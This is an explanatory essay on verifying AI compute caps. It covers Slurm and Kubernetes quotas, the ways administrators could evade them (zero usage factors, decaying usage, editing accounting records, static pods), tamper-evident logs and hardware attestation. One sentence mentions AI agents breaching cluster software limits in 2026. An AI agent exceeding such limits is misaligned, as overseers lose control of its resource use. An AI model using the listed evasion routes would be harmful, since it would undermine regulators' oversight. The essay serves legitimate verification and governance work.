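# Can compute-use restrictions enforced by the operator's own software be trusted?

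## Rules on the use of AI computing, and who enforces them

Compute-use restrictions are rules on how much processing AI developers may do, for what purpose and on whose chips. Governments have mostly only required companies to report large training runs or barred certain buyers from advanced chips. Researchers have proposed stricter rules, such as a cap on the size of any training run or a worldwide pause. Under almost all of these rules, the company being regulated, or the cloud provider that rents it machines, also runs the software that measures the computing and could stop it. How far anyone else can rely on that software depends on what the rule requires and who has to be convinced that it is being followed.

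### Chips, training and FLOP

"Compute" means the processing that AI chips do. An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU, is a processor built for the large matrix multiplications that make up most of a neural network's computation. Operators keep these chips in data centres, which are buildings or parts of buildings that house computer systems. Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the world has tens of thousands of data centres, and they expect only a small fraction to hold AI chips.

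Training sets a model's weights, also called parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Chips process text or other data in small pieces called tokens, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly after each batch. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes large training runs as occupying hundreds or thousands of linked chips for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs, such as answers to users. The same chips can do both, so counting the chips in a building does not show whether they are being used for training or inference.

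Rule-makers are drawn to compute because it is physical. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that data and algorithms are easy to copy, while inspectors can find chips, measure their capacity and, if necessary, withhold them. Supply is also concentrated, with TSMC making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

The usual unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind that neural networks perform in bulk. FLOP/s is the rate per second. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two ways to estimate a run's total. One starts from the model:

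C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is a rule of thumb for standard large language models: about two operations per parameter to pass a token forward through the model, and about four more to work out how the weights should change. The other way starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H each chip's peak rate, and U the share of that peak the chips reach.

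By the first formula, training a model with 200 billion parameters (2 × 10¹¹) on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10¹³) takes 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in the Commission's examples, but chips lose time waiting for data and for each other, so this example assumes an effective rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or about 40% of the peak. Ten thousand such chips do 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and finish in 4.5 million seconds, or about 52 days, using 12.5 million chip-hours. Five thousand chips would need 104 days and the same 12.5 million chip-hours, so a limit on only the number of chips, or only the length of a run, does not limit the total compute used in training.

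The inputs to the formulas depend partly on accounting rules. Under the guidelines, a provider counts the computing that generated private synthetic training data, including samples it later threw away. It may leave out model evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model from which the new one learned. Whether an hour of identical work on the same chip counts can therefore depend on what the provider did with the results. A meter on the chip could not determine which hours count without some record of their purpose.

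### What the rules require

Reporting thresholds are the mildest kind of rule. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the US government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data (Federal Register, 2023). It also required owners of very large computing clusters to report their location and total computing power. The threshold for a cluster was a theoretical 10²⁰ operations per second within one data centre, equal to about 100,000 H100s at the Commission's peak rate. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and a further order told officials to review every action taken under it (Federal Register, 2025).

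The European Union's threshold, which is still in force, is a tenth of the former American one. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so classifies it as having systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* gives this figure in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. The run worked out above would exceed the European threshold but fall well short of the American one. Exceeding the threshold does not prohibit anything, but the provider must evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

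The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold may soon be outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one. It matters more for trust that the compute figures come from the providers themselves. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of expecting to, and must supply its own compute estimate and method, as PPC Land reported in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The Commission's guidelines accept any method that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%, so a company that honestly reports 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP may have used slightly more than 10²⁵.

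Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). These powers give companies a reason to be truthful in their self-reports, but do not by themselves give the Commission measurements from the companies' machines.

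A cap goes further and forbids any run above a set size. The clearest example is a 2023 proposal, cited by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, in which Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil outlined an international treaty with a global compute cap. Scher and Thiergart use a cap of this kind as one of their test cases for verification, because the size of a run is sometimes a rough proxy for the danger of the resulting model. This proxy weakens over time as better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. A cap also has to count computing cumulatively, because training can stop and resume from saved weights, and a developer could otherwise split one forbidden run into several permitted ones. The Commission's method does this by including the computing behind any existing weights that a new model starts from.

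During a pause, the permitted amount of training drops to zero, at least for some class of models. Scher and Thiergart describe a global pause in which frontier development stops until people understand the safety of advanced systems much better. In 2026, some developers temporarily halted parts of their own training. A pause is simpler to state than a cap but in one respect harder to police, because inference usually continues and keeps the chips busy. Some of that inference may also contribute to training. A company could use the pause to generate synthetic data for its next model, and under the EU's method the compute used to generate that data would later count towards the model's training compute.

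Other rules limit who may use the chips. In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce introduced export controls blocking the sale of high-performance chips to China, partly, as Shavit notes, out of concern that buyers might use them to develop weapons or commit human rights abuses. Enforcing such a rule requires knowing where the chips went and who is using them, but not measuring training runs. Remote access needs its own rules, because a customer who can't buy the chips might still rent them in another country. As a first attempt, Executive Order 14110 instructed the Commerce Department to propose requiring US cloud providers to report large training runs by foreign customers.

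### "This run used X" and "no other run took place"

Each of these rules calls for evidence of a positive claim, such as that a run used 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a negative claim, such as that no other run took place. A company that truthfully reports one large run has still broken a reporting rule if it conducted a second one in secret. Under a complete pause on training, only the negative claim matters.

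Positive claims are easier to verify because the party making them can produce what it claims exists. The developer has the run's logs, data and saved weights, and a checker can test whether they are consistent. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares this with AI capabilities, which a state can demonstrate if it has them but has nothing to show if it lacks them. Likewise, a state can give a credible account of what a given research team does but will struggle to establish that no other team exists.

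In the example, 10,000 chips supply 87.6 million chip-hours in a year, and the declared run uses a seventh of them. Perfect records of that run don't show what happened to the other six-sevenths. The operator could have used them for customer inference, or for six more runs of the same size.

Harack and colleagues describe how inspectors check for undeclared activity in practice. Inspectors start with declared sites and activities, which are finite and can be checked, while also searching for omissions and inconsistencies. They can also use the fact that a company has a finite amount of computing. The more of it the company can tie to permitted work, the less remains for hidden work, so the claim that no other run took place depends on how much computing is unaccounted for. Shavit's design for monitoring chips uses the same approach, in which a company shows that it did not carry out a forbidden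 run partly by proving which runs it did carry out.

The arithmetic covers only known chips. Millions of relevant chips already exist, and Scher and Thiergart know of no central effort to track them. Shavit concedes that his system could not detect training runs below a certain size, because developers could use older chips without the necessary security features or train less efficiently on consumer hardware. If developers learn to train efficiently across distant sites, they could also split a hidden run among several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each, which is why Scher and Thiergart would monitor even fairly small data centres.

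### Who controls the machines, and who needs convincing

In the literature on verification, the party that must show compliance is the prover, and the party that wants to confirm it is the verifier. Shavit treats the prover as a "covert adversary", one that may gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. How far such a prover can break the rule undetected depends largely on who has administrator rights on the machines, meaning the power to change their software, settings and logs. Four relationships between prover and verifier cover most cases.

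| Relationship | Who controls the machines | Who needs convincing |
|---|---|---|
| Manager and employee | The company, through its administrators | The manager |
| Cloud provider and tenant | The provider | The provider |
| Regulator and operator | The operator | The regulator |
| State and state | An operator under the first state's authority, or that state itself | The other state |

A manager who wants to keep employees within a computing budget is in the best position to enforce the limit. The company owns the machines, and its scheduler, the software that decides which jobs run on which chips, can refuse a job that exceeds the limit. An ordinary researcher cannot rewrite that software. Enforcement fails when the employee is an administrator, or when the manager wants to break the rule.

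A cloud provider is in a similar position towards a tenant, the customer who rents computing. The tenant has no administrator rights on the host machines. The provider knows how many chips it has assigned and for how long, but may know much less about what the tenant does with them. This has prompted proposals to use the provider as a go-between. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which a developer notifies its government before training a highly capable model, and the cloud provider checks for that notification before granting access to the chips. The scheme only works where the provider and developer are separate, so it doesn't work for a developer with its own data centres.

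A regulator that doubts an operator's compliance has to rely on machines, logs and reports that the operator controls. Software that works very well against a disobedient employee gives the regulator little protection, since the operator can alter it. The regulator can legally demand records and impose penalties, and employees may talk. Even so, the UN board considers that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

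That legal backing largely disappears between states. The operator may be a government project, or a company whose government does not want it caught. Scher and Thiergart assume an adversary with physical access to the chips and perhaps billions of dollars to spend on evading the checks. They therefore want verification to make cheating many times more expensive, for instance by making a prohibited run take over 100 times as long. Each state usually has to prove its own compliance and verify that of others, and each has secrets that it does not want inspectors to see. Harack and colleagues note that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors because he feared that they would expose his security apparatus. But rival states have accepted intrusive checks before. For example, Russia allowed random US inspections of its missiles under the START treaties.

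One training run can involve several of these relationships. A tenant may train a model on a provider's chips, in a country whose regulator supervises the provider and whose government has made promises to another government. The provider's records may be enough for the provider, but the foreign government still has no reason to accept them. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after about five years of serious work, much of it on hardware that neither side would have to take on trust.

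## How an operator's scheduler enforces a rule, and where the operator can override it

Operators adopted schedulers to divide chips fairly between teams, long before anyone proposed caps on training. The same software can enforce a compute rule because it can refuse a job that is too large, stop one that has used up its allowance, and record each job's compute use for reporting.

Slurm, a free scheduler that many supercomputers and AI clusters use, is a convenient example because its developer publishes detailed manuals. Suppose a company must use less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train any model, and one of its researchers wants 10,000 chips for four weeks to train one.

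### One job, from submission to report

The researcher submits a short script and a request that gives the number of chips, the maximum running time and the account to charge. Accounts form a tree, like the departments of a company. The request goes to Slurm's controller, a program on a management server. The controller treats the job as a request for some chips for some period, plus any labels the researcher has attached, and does not analyse the training code.

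The controller must then verify who sent the request. *Accounting and Resource Limits*, a manual from Slurm's developer, SchedMD, recommends a tool called MUNGE for this. MUNGE attaches the sender's user number to each message and protects it with a secret key that the cluster's machines share. This prevents ordinary users from impersonating each other, but an administrator who can read the key can still send requests as any user.

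The operator's own admission script, if there is one, comes next. According to SchedMD's *Job Submit Plugin API*, this script can log, change or reject a request, and the manual's example rejects any job that doesn't specify a number of servers. A few similar lines could reject any job that exceeds a certain number of chip-hours or lacks a declared purpose. The script is a text file in the same directory as Slurm's main settings, so anyone who can edit that directory can edit the rule. If someone deletes or breaks the file while the controller is running, Slurm uses the last version that worked, which protects against mistakes but not against someone raising the limit in a valid script.

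On a rented cluster, the tenant may write the script. TensorWave's *job submission lua plugin*, a guide for the cloud company's customers, tells them to put their own script in a customer folder and notes that a script that fails to load may do nothing when a job arrives. A provider that wanted to restrict such a tenant would have to put its check elsewhere.

The controller also compares the request with the limits in its database. An administrator can set limits for a user, an account, the whole cluster or a "quality of service", a label that gives a class of jobs its own priority and limits. Slurm looks for most limits in a fixed order, starting with the quality of service, and applies the first one it finds. In an example from SchedMD's *Resource Limits*, a user with a personal limit of four simultaneous jobs may run 20, because the relevant quality of service allows 20. An auditor who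 checked only the user's own limit would get the wrong answer. Administrators can change all of these settings, and account "coordinators", often project managers, can change limits within their own accounts. SchedMD's *sacctmgr* advises choosing a trusted person as coordinator.

Once enough chips are free, the controller picks the servers and issues a digitally signed credential. As SchedMD explains, the signature confirms that the job may run on those servers, so the researcher cannot use the credential to start work on others. Anyone with full rights on a server, such as an administrator, can log in and start a training program directly without a credential, and Slurm will have no job record of it.

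While the job runs, Slurm measures its usage as the number of chips it holds multiplied by the time it holds them. When the job reaches a limit, the controller notifies the servers. According to SchedMD's *Job Launch Design Guide*, each server then signals the program to stop, waits for a set period, kills whatever is still running and reports back. During the wait, a training program may have time to save its weights, which would preserve the training done so far.

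Slurm's "safe" mode starts a job only if the remaining quota is large enough for the job to finish. SchedMD notes that a job started in this mode keeps running even if an administrator later lowers the quota. A company could therefore set its training quota to zero on the first day of a pause and still let a four-week run that had already started continue to the end. To stop the run immediately, an administrator has to cancel it or delete the database entry that entitles the user to run jobs.

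The controller sends its records to another program, which writes them to an ordinary database. That program's settings file contains the database login and password, and SchedMD tells administrators to restrict access to the file. The login normally has full rights over the accounting tables, so anyone with the login and password can edit an entry using standard database tools.

Slurm has no built-in step for reporting to a regulator. An employee queries the database, converts chip-hours into FLOP and sends the result, and can make a mistake or lie even if every earlier step worked. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the approaches of the EU, the US and the UK all relied on compute figures that companies reported themselves. None had an independent technical way to check those figures or whether a company had disclosed every relevant run.

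Kubernetes, another free system that AI companies commonly use, arranges the steps differently but gives the administrator much the same powers. Every request goes to a central server, which identifies the sender, checks the sender's permissions and applies admission rules. If an admission rule depends on an outside program that doesn't respond, the administrator's settings determine whether the request passes. The built-in quotas limit how many chips a team can request at one time, not its total chip-hours over several months, so an operator enforcing a cap on training would have to add a meter. The Kubernetes documentation also describes "static pods", programs that a server starts from files on its own disk. A static pod that fails the admission check still runs, and the central server doesn't list it.

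### Converting a cap into chip-hours

The company's cap is in FLOP, but Slurm counts chip-minutes. For the Commission's hardware formula, the scheduler can supply the number of chips and the duration, and the chip's specifications supply the peak rate. The scheduler does not measure how much of that peak the chips actually reach, so the operator has to assume an effective rate. With the 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s from the earlier example, the cap becomes:

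10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds ≈ 6.9 million chip-hours

An administrator would enter this in Slurm as about 417 million GPU-minutes. Ten thousand chips use it up in 29 days, so the researcher's four-week job just fits. The 52-day run from the earlier example would stop a little over halfway through.

If engineers then improve the training code so that each chip reaches 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the same 6.9 million chip-hours produce 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 50% over the cap, even though every entry in the scheduler's records is correct.

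| Actual rate per chip (FLOP/s) | Compute after 6.9 million chip-hours | Chip-hours that reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10¹⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 6.9 million |
| 6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 million |
| 9.89 × 10¹⁴ (the H100's peak in the Commission's examples) | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 million |

If the company reported 10²⁵ FLOP for the run in the middle row, it would understate the true figure by a third, slightly more than the 30% error that the Commission's guidelines accept. This error favours the company, and it is likely to grow because chip time is expensive and engineers have a strong incentive to get more computation out of each hour.

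To be safe, the operator could assume that the chips always run at their peak and set the quota at 2.8 million chip-hours. A run at the original 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would then stop at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 40% of what the rule allows. A run could still exceed the limit, because an H100's peak is roughly twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Idle chips make chip-hours overstate the computation done, because Slurm charges a job for the chips it holds even while they wait for data.

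The Commission's other formula avoids the problem by using the number of parameters and training tokens. But those figures come from the developer's training program, and the scheduler cannot check them.

### Two jobs that train one model

Suppose the company trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 20% above the cap, but splits the run into two jobs of 6 × 10²⁴. The first job uses 4.2 million chip-hours at the assumed rate, saves the weights and ends. The second loads those weights and trains for another 4.2 million. Slurm can limit the chip-minutes that any one job uses, but a limit equal to 6.9 million chip-hours would allow both jobs. The split would also look normal, because chips in a large cluster fail often enough that training programs regularly save their weights and restart from them.

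Slurm also offers a cumulative limit, which SchedMD describes as covering the past, present and future jobs of an account and its sub-accounts. With 4.2 million chip-hours already used, the second job would reach the limit after another 2.8 million, and Slurm would kill it. In safe mode, Slurm would not start the job.

The cumulative limit has a complication, which is that old usage decays. This makes sense when the purpose is to share machines fairly, since a team that was greedy last spring shouldn't go to the back of the queue for ever. It makes much less sense for a cap on training. If a cluster runs R chips continuously and recorded usage halves every T hours, the count levels off at:

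R × T ÷ ln 2

For 10,000 chips and a half-life of one week (168 hours), the count can't rise above about 2.4 million chip-hours. The company could train the same model for years without reaching the cap of 6.9 million. To make the cap work, an administrator has to turn off the decay and any scheduled reset of the count.

SchedMD warns that Slurm does not enforce a cumulative limit at the top of the account tree, even though it may display one, so a company-wide cap has to be set on an account below it. The limit also applies to an account rather than to a model. If the second job runs under another team's account, the count for that account may start from zero. A single cap on a parent account covering all the teams would count both jobs, but it would also count customer inference, model evaluations and failed experiments, which the European rules leave out. The operator therefore has to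 keep a separate account for each model and its descendants and rely on staff to charge each job to the right one, because Slurm does not itself trace a file of weights back to the job that produced it.

### How the limits fail

Some failures begin with a wrong or missing label. Slurm doesn't check whether a job filed under "inference" is really inference. The mistake may be honest, for example when a model's outputs go to customers and later also into a training dataset. In SchedMD's example of a missing label, a user is limited to one GPU of a particular model, the Tesla. If the user requests two GPUs without naming a model, Slurm doesn't apply the limit and may assign two Teslas. An admission script prevents this by forcing users to name the model.

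Administrators can also grant exemptions. They can give a class of jobs a usage factor of zero, so that those jobs don't count toward the quota, or apply a multiplier that doubles an account's limits. They can also reset an account's recorded usage to zero. All of these have innocent uses, such as compensating a team that lost a week's work to a faulty server, but an administrator can use the same commands to break a cap. However, SchedMD notes that the database program logs changes to accounts and limits, with the time and the name of the person responsible. An auditor who added up the usage of individual jobs should also find that it exceeds the total counted against the quota.

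Training on machines outside the scheduler leaves fewer traces. The company might have a second cluster, rent from another provider, or withdraw some servers for "maintenance" and train on them. Slurm records who took a server out of service, when, and the stated reason, but not what the server did afterwards. The scheduler's records could be accurate and complete for every job it ran and still omit a forbidden run, so they are evidence about the declared runs but only weak evidence that there were no others.

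An administrator may alter the records later. SchedMD's manual describes a command that replaces the recorded resources of a finished job and warns that the original value is permanently lost. However, the manual's list of fields that users can change after a job ends omits this one, so it is unclear whether the command still works. Anyone with the database password could make the same change directly, bypassing the program that logs such actions. Slurm can also delete job records under an ordinary retention policy, for example after 12 months, and the operator decides whether to keep an archive.

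Finally, the software may be set up badly. Slurm does not enforce account limits until an administrator turns enforcement on, and it does not track GPUs by default. One setting in SchedMD's manual enforces limits without storing any record of individual jobs. If the database is down long enough, the controller's queue fills up and the controller starts to drop records. Slurm also has a repair tool for jobs that finished without the database recording an end time. By default, it sets the end time to the latest of when the job was submitted, became eligible to run, and started. For a job that ran normally, that is the start time, so the accounts could show a month of training as having taken no time.

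An outsider who found such a gap would struggle to tell whether it was accidental or deliberate. Shavit's covert adversary would therefore do better to leave a known fault unrepaired than to forge a record.

### Logs that reveal later changes

Software can make it much harder to alter records unnoticed. The usual method relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints that a program calculates from data. A change of one character produces a completely different hash, and there is no practical way to construct a second record with the same hash as the first. In a hash-chained log, the program calculates each hash from the new record and the hash before it:

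hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here rₙ is the nth record, hₙ₋₁ is the previous hash, and H is the function that calculates the hash. If someone changes record 500, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. Deleting or reordering records breaks the chain in the same way.

The chain is of little use if the operator holds the only copy, since it could alter a record and recalculate all the later hashes in moments. The operator has to deposit the latest hash with someone outside its control at regular intervals, for example by sending it to the regulator every hour. The hash is only a few dozen characters long and reveals nothing about the jobs. When an inspector asks for the full log, its hashes must match the deposited ones. The operator can still rewrite records made since the last deposit, but it can't rewrite older ones undetected. If there are several verifiers, they need to compare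 their deposits, because the operator could otherwise keep a separate log for each.

A related structure, the Merkle tree, combines the hashes in pairs until only one remains. It lets the operator prove that a record was in the log without handing over the others. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes an audit that uses this. The auditor picks items at random, and for each one the operator must show that it belongs to an earlier commitment, then repeat the computation to show that the declaration was accurate.

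Without such a second check, the log proves only that the operator made a certain statement by a certain time. Gloria Z divides the verification of a company's declarations into checking whether they are accurate, whether they are complete, and whether the declared work follows the rules. A hash chain can't establish any of these. It would preserve a false entry that recorded a training job as inference, and it would contain no entry for a job run on a server outside the scheduler. To have more confidence in new entries, the verifier would need hardware attestation that the program writing them is the version it reviewed.

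Even so, early deposits make cheating harder. A company that wants to cheat must falsify its log before it knows which jobs an inspector will choose or what other evidence will turn up. If electricity bills, staff messages or customer invoices later contradict the log, the company can no longer change it to match.

### What self-enforcement does achieve

Most people who might exceed a compute limit are researchers who mistype a number, forget to stop a job or don't know about the rule. A correctly configured scheduler reliably stops both them and ordinary employees who try to exceed the limit on purpose. AI agents running on a cluster may also breach its software limits, as incidents in 2026 showed.

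Administrators are harder to restrain, but the company can divide their powers. One team might run the scheduler while another holds the database password, and changing a training limit might need approval from both. The company can deposit the hashes with its legal department or board as well as with a regulator. A single administrator would then need an accomplice. If senior management ordered the cheating, several people would have to carry it out, and any of them might later talk to an investigator. These measures would not reliably stop a determined company or state, but they make a secret violation harder to organise.

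Ansari rates cloud providers' metadata and billing records as a monitoring method deployable today, since providers already collect chip-hours, chip types, power draw and network use for commercial reasons. A provider loses money if it undercounts its tenants' chip-hours, so it has good reason to count them accurately. A developer metering its own data centre lacks that incentive. Ansari also points out that each provider's records cover only its own business and leave out machines that a company runs for itself.

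Detailed logs help a regulator mainly because they contain many specific, testable claims. An inspector can compare a list of jobs, including their times, servers and accounts, with purchase records and power use, but can do little to check a bare statement that a model used 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A false list also takes more effort to maintain than a single false figure.

### The Volkswagen precedent

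Regulators have already dealt with a company whose own software misled them. On 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a notice of violation to Volkswagen over roughly half a million diesel cars sold in the United States from the 2009 model year onwards. The cars had passed the official emissions test, which is done in a laboratory with the car on rollers. According to the notice, the engine software detected when a test was under way from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The emission controls worked fully during a test, but the software made them less effective on the road, where emissions of nitrogen oxides rose to between 10 and 40 times the permitted level.

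Regulators measured the exhaust of Volkswagen's cars themselves with accurate laboratory instruments, but always under the same published conditions, which the company's software could recognise. A data-centre operator would have a similar advantage if inspectors announced their visits or examined only the jobs that the scheduler listed.

Outside tests exposed the problem. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, fitted portable instruments to diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Their results, published in 2014, showed far higher emissions from two Volkswagen models than laboratory tests had. For about a year Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and it recalled cars for a software update that made little difference. It admitted to the device only after the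 EPA and California's air regulator made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation.

The researchers could test a Volkswagen without reading the company's code or getting its permission, because they needed only a car, which anyone could buy or rent, and a way to measure its exhaust emissions. A data centre is harder to test because outsiders cannot take one away and run it themselves. They can measure some things from outside the site, such as heat and electricity supply, but they need the operator's cooperation or a legal right of entry to attach instruments to the chips.

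## Proving which software is running with a hardware root of trust

An inspector can't confirm which scheduler a company is running just by logging into its management server and reading the version number and limits. The operator's own software produces that display, and a modified scheduler can show the approved version number. Adding a second program to check the scheduler doesn't solve the problem, because the operator could have modified that program too. A hardware root of trust is a component whose first instructions and secret key the chip maker fixes at manufacture, which gives the inspector a starting point that the operator can't change with software. The inspector then has to trust the chip maker instead of the operator on this point.

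### Recording each component before it runs

A server starts in stages. Fixed code in the processor's read-only memory runs first and loads the firmware, which sets up memory and attached devices. The firmware loads the bootloader, the bootloader loads the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel starts applications such as Slurm's controller.

In measured boot, each stage calculates a hash of the next one and records it before handing over control. The record goes into a measurement register, a small store in the hardware that returns to zero when the machine restarts. Software can't write a value of its choice there. It can only update the register using this formula:

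new value = H(old value, H(next component))

For the scheduler's server, the register goes through four values:

R₁ = H(0, H(firmware))
R₂ = H(R₁, H(bootloader))
R₃ = H(R₂, H(kernel))
R₄ = H(R₃, H(scheduler))

Suppose an administrator alters the bootloader to load a kernel with a back door. The firmware hashes the altered bootloader and updates the register before the bootloader's first instruction runs, so R₂ is wrong. The altered bootloader can falsify every later measurement, for example by recording the approved kernel's hash while loading a different kernel. But to bring the register back to the approved R₃, it would need an input that combines with the wrong R₂ to give that value, and there is no practical way to find one. Restarting the machine clears the register, but the firmware then measures the altered bootloader again.

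The hardware updates the register with the same formula as a hash-chained log, but here the operator can't recalculate the chain because the hardware has no command for rewriting the register. Nothing measures the fixed code that runs first, so every later measurement depends on that code being correct.

Secure boot blocks any component that lacks a valid signature from an approved key, while measured boot lets any component run but records which one it was. Secure boot helps a company keep intruders' software off its servers. It helps a regulator less, because the operator can often choose the approved keys or turn the feature off, and because an old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature. The two work well together because measured boot can record whether secure boot was on.

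### From a register to a signed report

The inspector still needs a way to read the register without relying on the operator's software. Attestation does this in five steps:

1. The inspector's computer sends the server a fresh random number.
2. The server's security hardware puts that number, the measurements and its own firmware version into a report, and signs the report with a secret key unique to the chip.
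3. The inspector's computer checks the signature against the chip's certificate, in which the chip maker vouches for the key. A chain of certificates leads from there to the maker's root key, which the inspector already has.
4. It confirms that the random number is the one it sent and that the firmware version has no known holes.
5. It compares the measurements with a list of approved values.

Without the random number, the operator could replay a report from when the server ran the approved software, and without the certificates, it could sign a false report with its own key. The report usually also covers the key for the server's encrypted connection. If it didn't, the operator could forward the inspector's random number to another machine running the approved software, collect a valid report from it, and keep running other software on the machine being inspected.

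The signing component may be a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip that holds measurement registers and keys. A TPM records which programs the server loaded but doesn't protect them while they run. An administrator could alter the scheduler in memory after start-up without changing the registers. A trusted execution environment (TEE) adds that protection by isolating a program and its data from the administrator.

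The most useful TEEs for data centres are confidential virtual machines. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and the program on the host that creates and runs it is the hypervisor. Normally the hypervisor and the host's administrator can read everything in a virtual machine's memory. AMD's SEV-SNP encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key and uses a hardware table of memory ownership to stop the hypervisor from tampering. Intel's equivalent is TDX. The hypervisor still allocates memory, disks and devices, and Gloria Z notes that it can still observe memory access patterns. The signed report covers the virtual machine, which may be one of several on the host.

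AI chips need their own reports because a processor's report doesn't cover the GPUs attached to it. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Software in the confidential virtual machine fetches the GPU's certificate, traces it to NVIDIA's root certificate, and compares the GPU's measurements with NVIDIA's reference values. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the results of these checks also show whether a certificate has expired and whether the revocation information is current. The processor and GPU agree on keys so that only encrypted data passes between them. According to Alibaba Cloud, the host can still reset the GPU but can't read its data.

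NVIDIA explains that whether a GPU becomes available after attestation depends on the results and on an "appraisal policy", so whoever writes the policy decides what counts as a pass. One option for doing the check is Intel's service, which verifies the processor's report itself and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel's issues no result. A data centre that needed this result before starting work might stand idle during an outage, and a foreign government would have to trust two American companies. NVIDIA's tools can also do the check locally, which avoids the outage but still relies on NVIDIA's certificates.

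In April 2026, Ansari considered the lack of support for workloads on several GPUs to be the central limitation of this technology. That assessment now looks at least partly out of date, because Google Cloud documents a report format for multiple GPUs and another for the switches that connect them. But with eight GPUs to a server, attesting a training run on 10,000 chips requires current reports from 1,250 servers. Google's documentation doesn't show that anyone has done this.

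### Private AI services already in use

Companies have built attestation into consumer products. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Google's Private AI Compute and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp all run AI models on company servers for people who don't want the company to see their data. Gloria Z finds a consistent pattern in these designs, in which the user's device verifies a report from the server, then opens an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected environment.

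WhatsApp uses Private Processing for tasks such as summarising messages. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes how the phone obtains an anonymous credential and connects through an outside relay that hides its internet address. The phone then checks the report from a confidential virtual machine. It also requires proof, signed by the internet company Cloudflare, that the measurement appears in a public log of approved software. If either check fails, the phone closes the connection without sending any messages. That virtual machine makes similar checks on the machines that run the language model.

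Meta designed the system to prove that neither its staff nor anyone else can read the messages, and that nobody can secretly direct one user's messages to a compromised server. Neither claim covers how much computing Meta does, so it could pass every check that users' phones make while training a forbidden model on other servers.

The phone can also enforce the check by withholding the messages from a server that fails it. A regulator usually has nothing comparable to withhold from a company that already owns its chips, data and model weights.

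Even so, the services show that attestation can work at scale, and companies have a commercial reason to keep improving it. Gloria Z proposes building on these services. An auditor could request the same reports that a user's device requests, and the measured software could also log how much computing each job uses or apply safety checks. Ansari thinks existing commercial attestation could support some governance uses fairly soon, but that resisting a state with physical access to the chips requires more research.

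### Designing an attested scheduler

Suppose the company with the 10²⁵ FLOP cap agrees to run its scheduler in a confidential virtual machine. The regulator wants evidence that the cap is in force and that administrators can't secretly lift it.

The company first separates settings that can break the rule from those that can't. The software image contains the scheduler, the admission script and a policy file, which sets the quota of 6.9 million chip-hours, turns off the decay of old usage and turns on the enforcement of limits. The image also includes the exemption list, which names every account with a usage factor of zero and everyone who may reset a count. Because the measurement covers all these files, raising the quota or adding an exemption changes the hash. Administrators can still edit everyday settings such as job priorities outside the image, but the program must reject any that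 would loosen the policy.

The regulator then reviews the source code. But the server runs a compiled program, and a hash of that program doesn't show which source code it came from. The company can fix this with a reproducible build, in which it specifies the exact version of every tool and library so that anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file with the same hash. Gloria Z. says full reproducibility is still uncommon. A common substitute is to have a trusted outside service compile the program and sign a record of what went into it.

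*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what can go wrong without reproducible builds. At the time of the assessment, Meta's engineers compiled by hand a start-up component that checks the kernel's 32-byte hash. A single engineer could have substituted a version that checked only the first four bytes. Four bytes have only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a computer could find a matching malicious file by trial and error. The substituted component would have behaved normally in every ordinary test. Meta has since automated its builds and now records where each component came from, but outsiders still can't reproduce the whole image.

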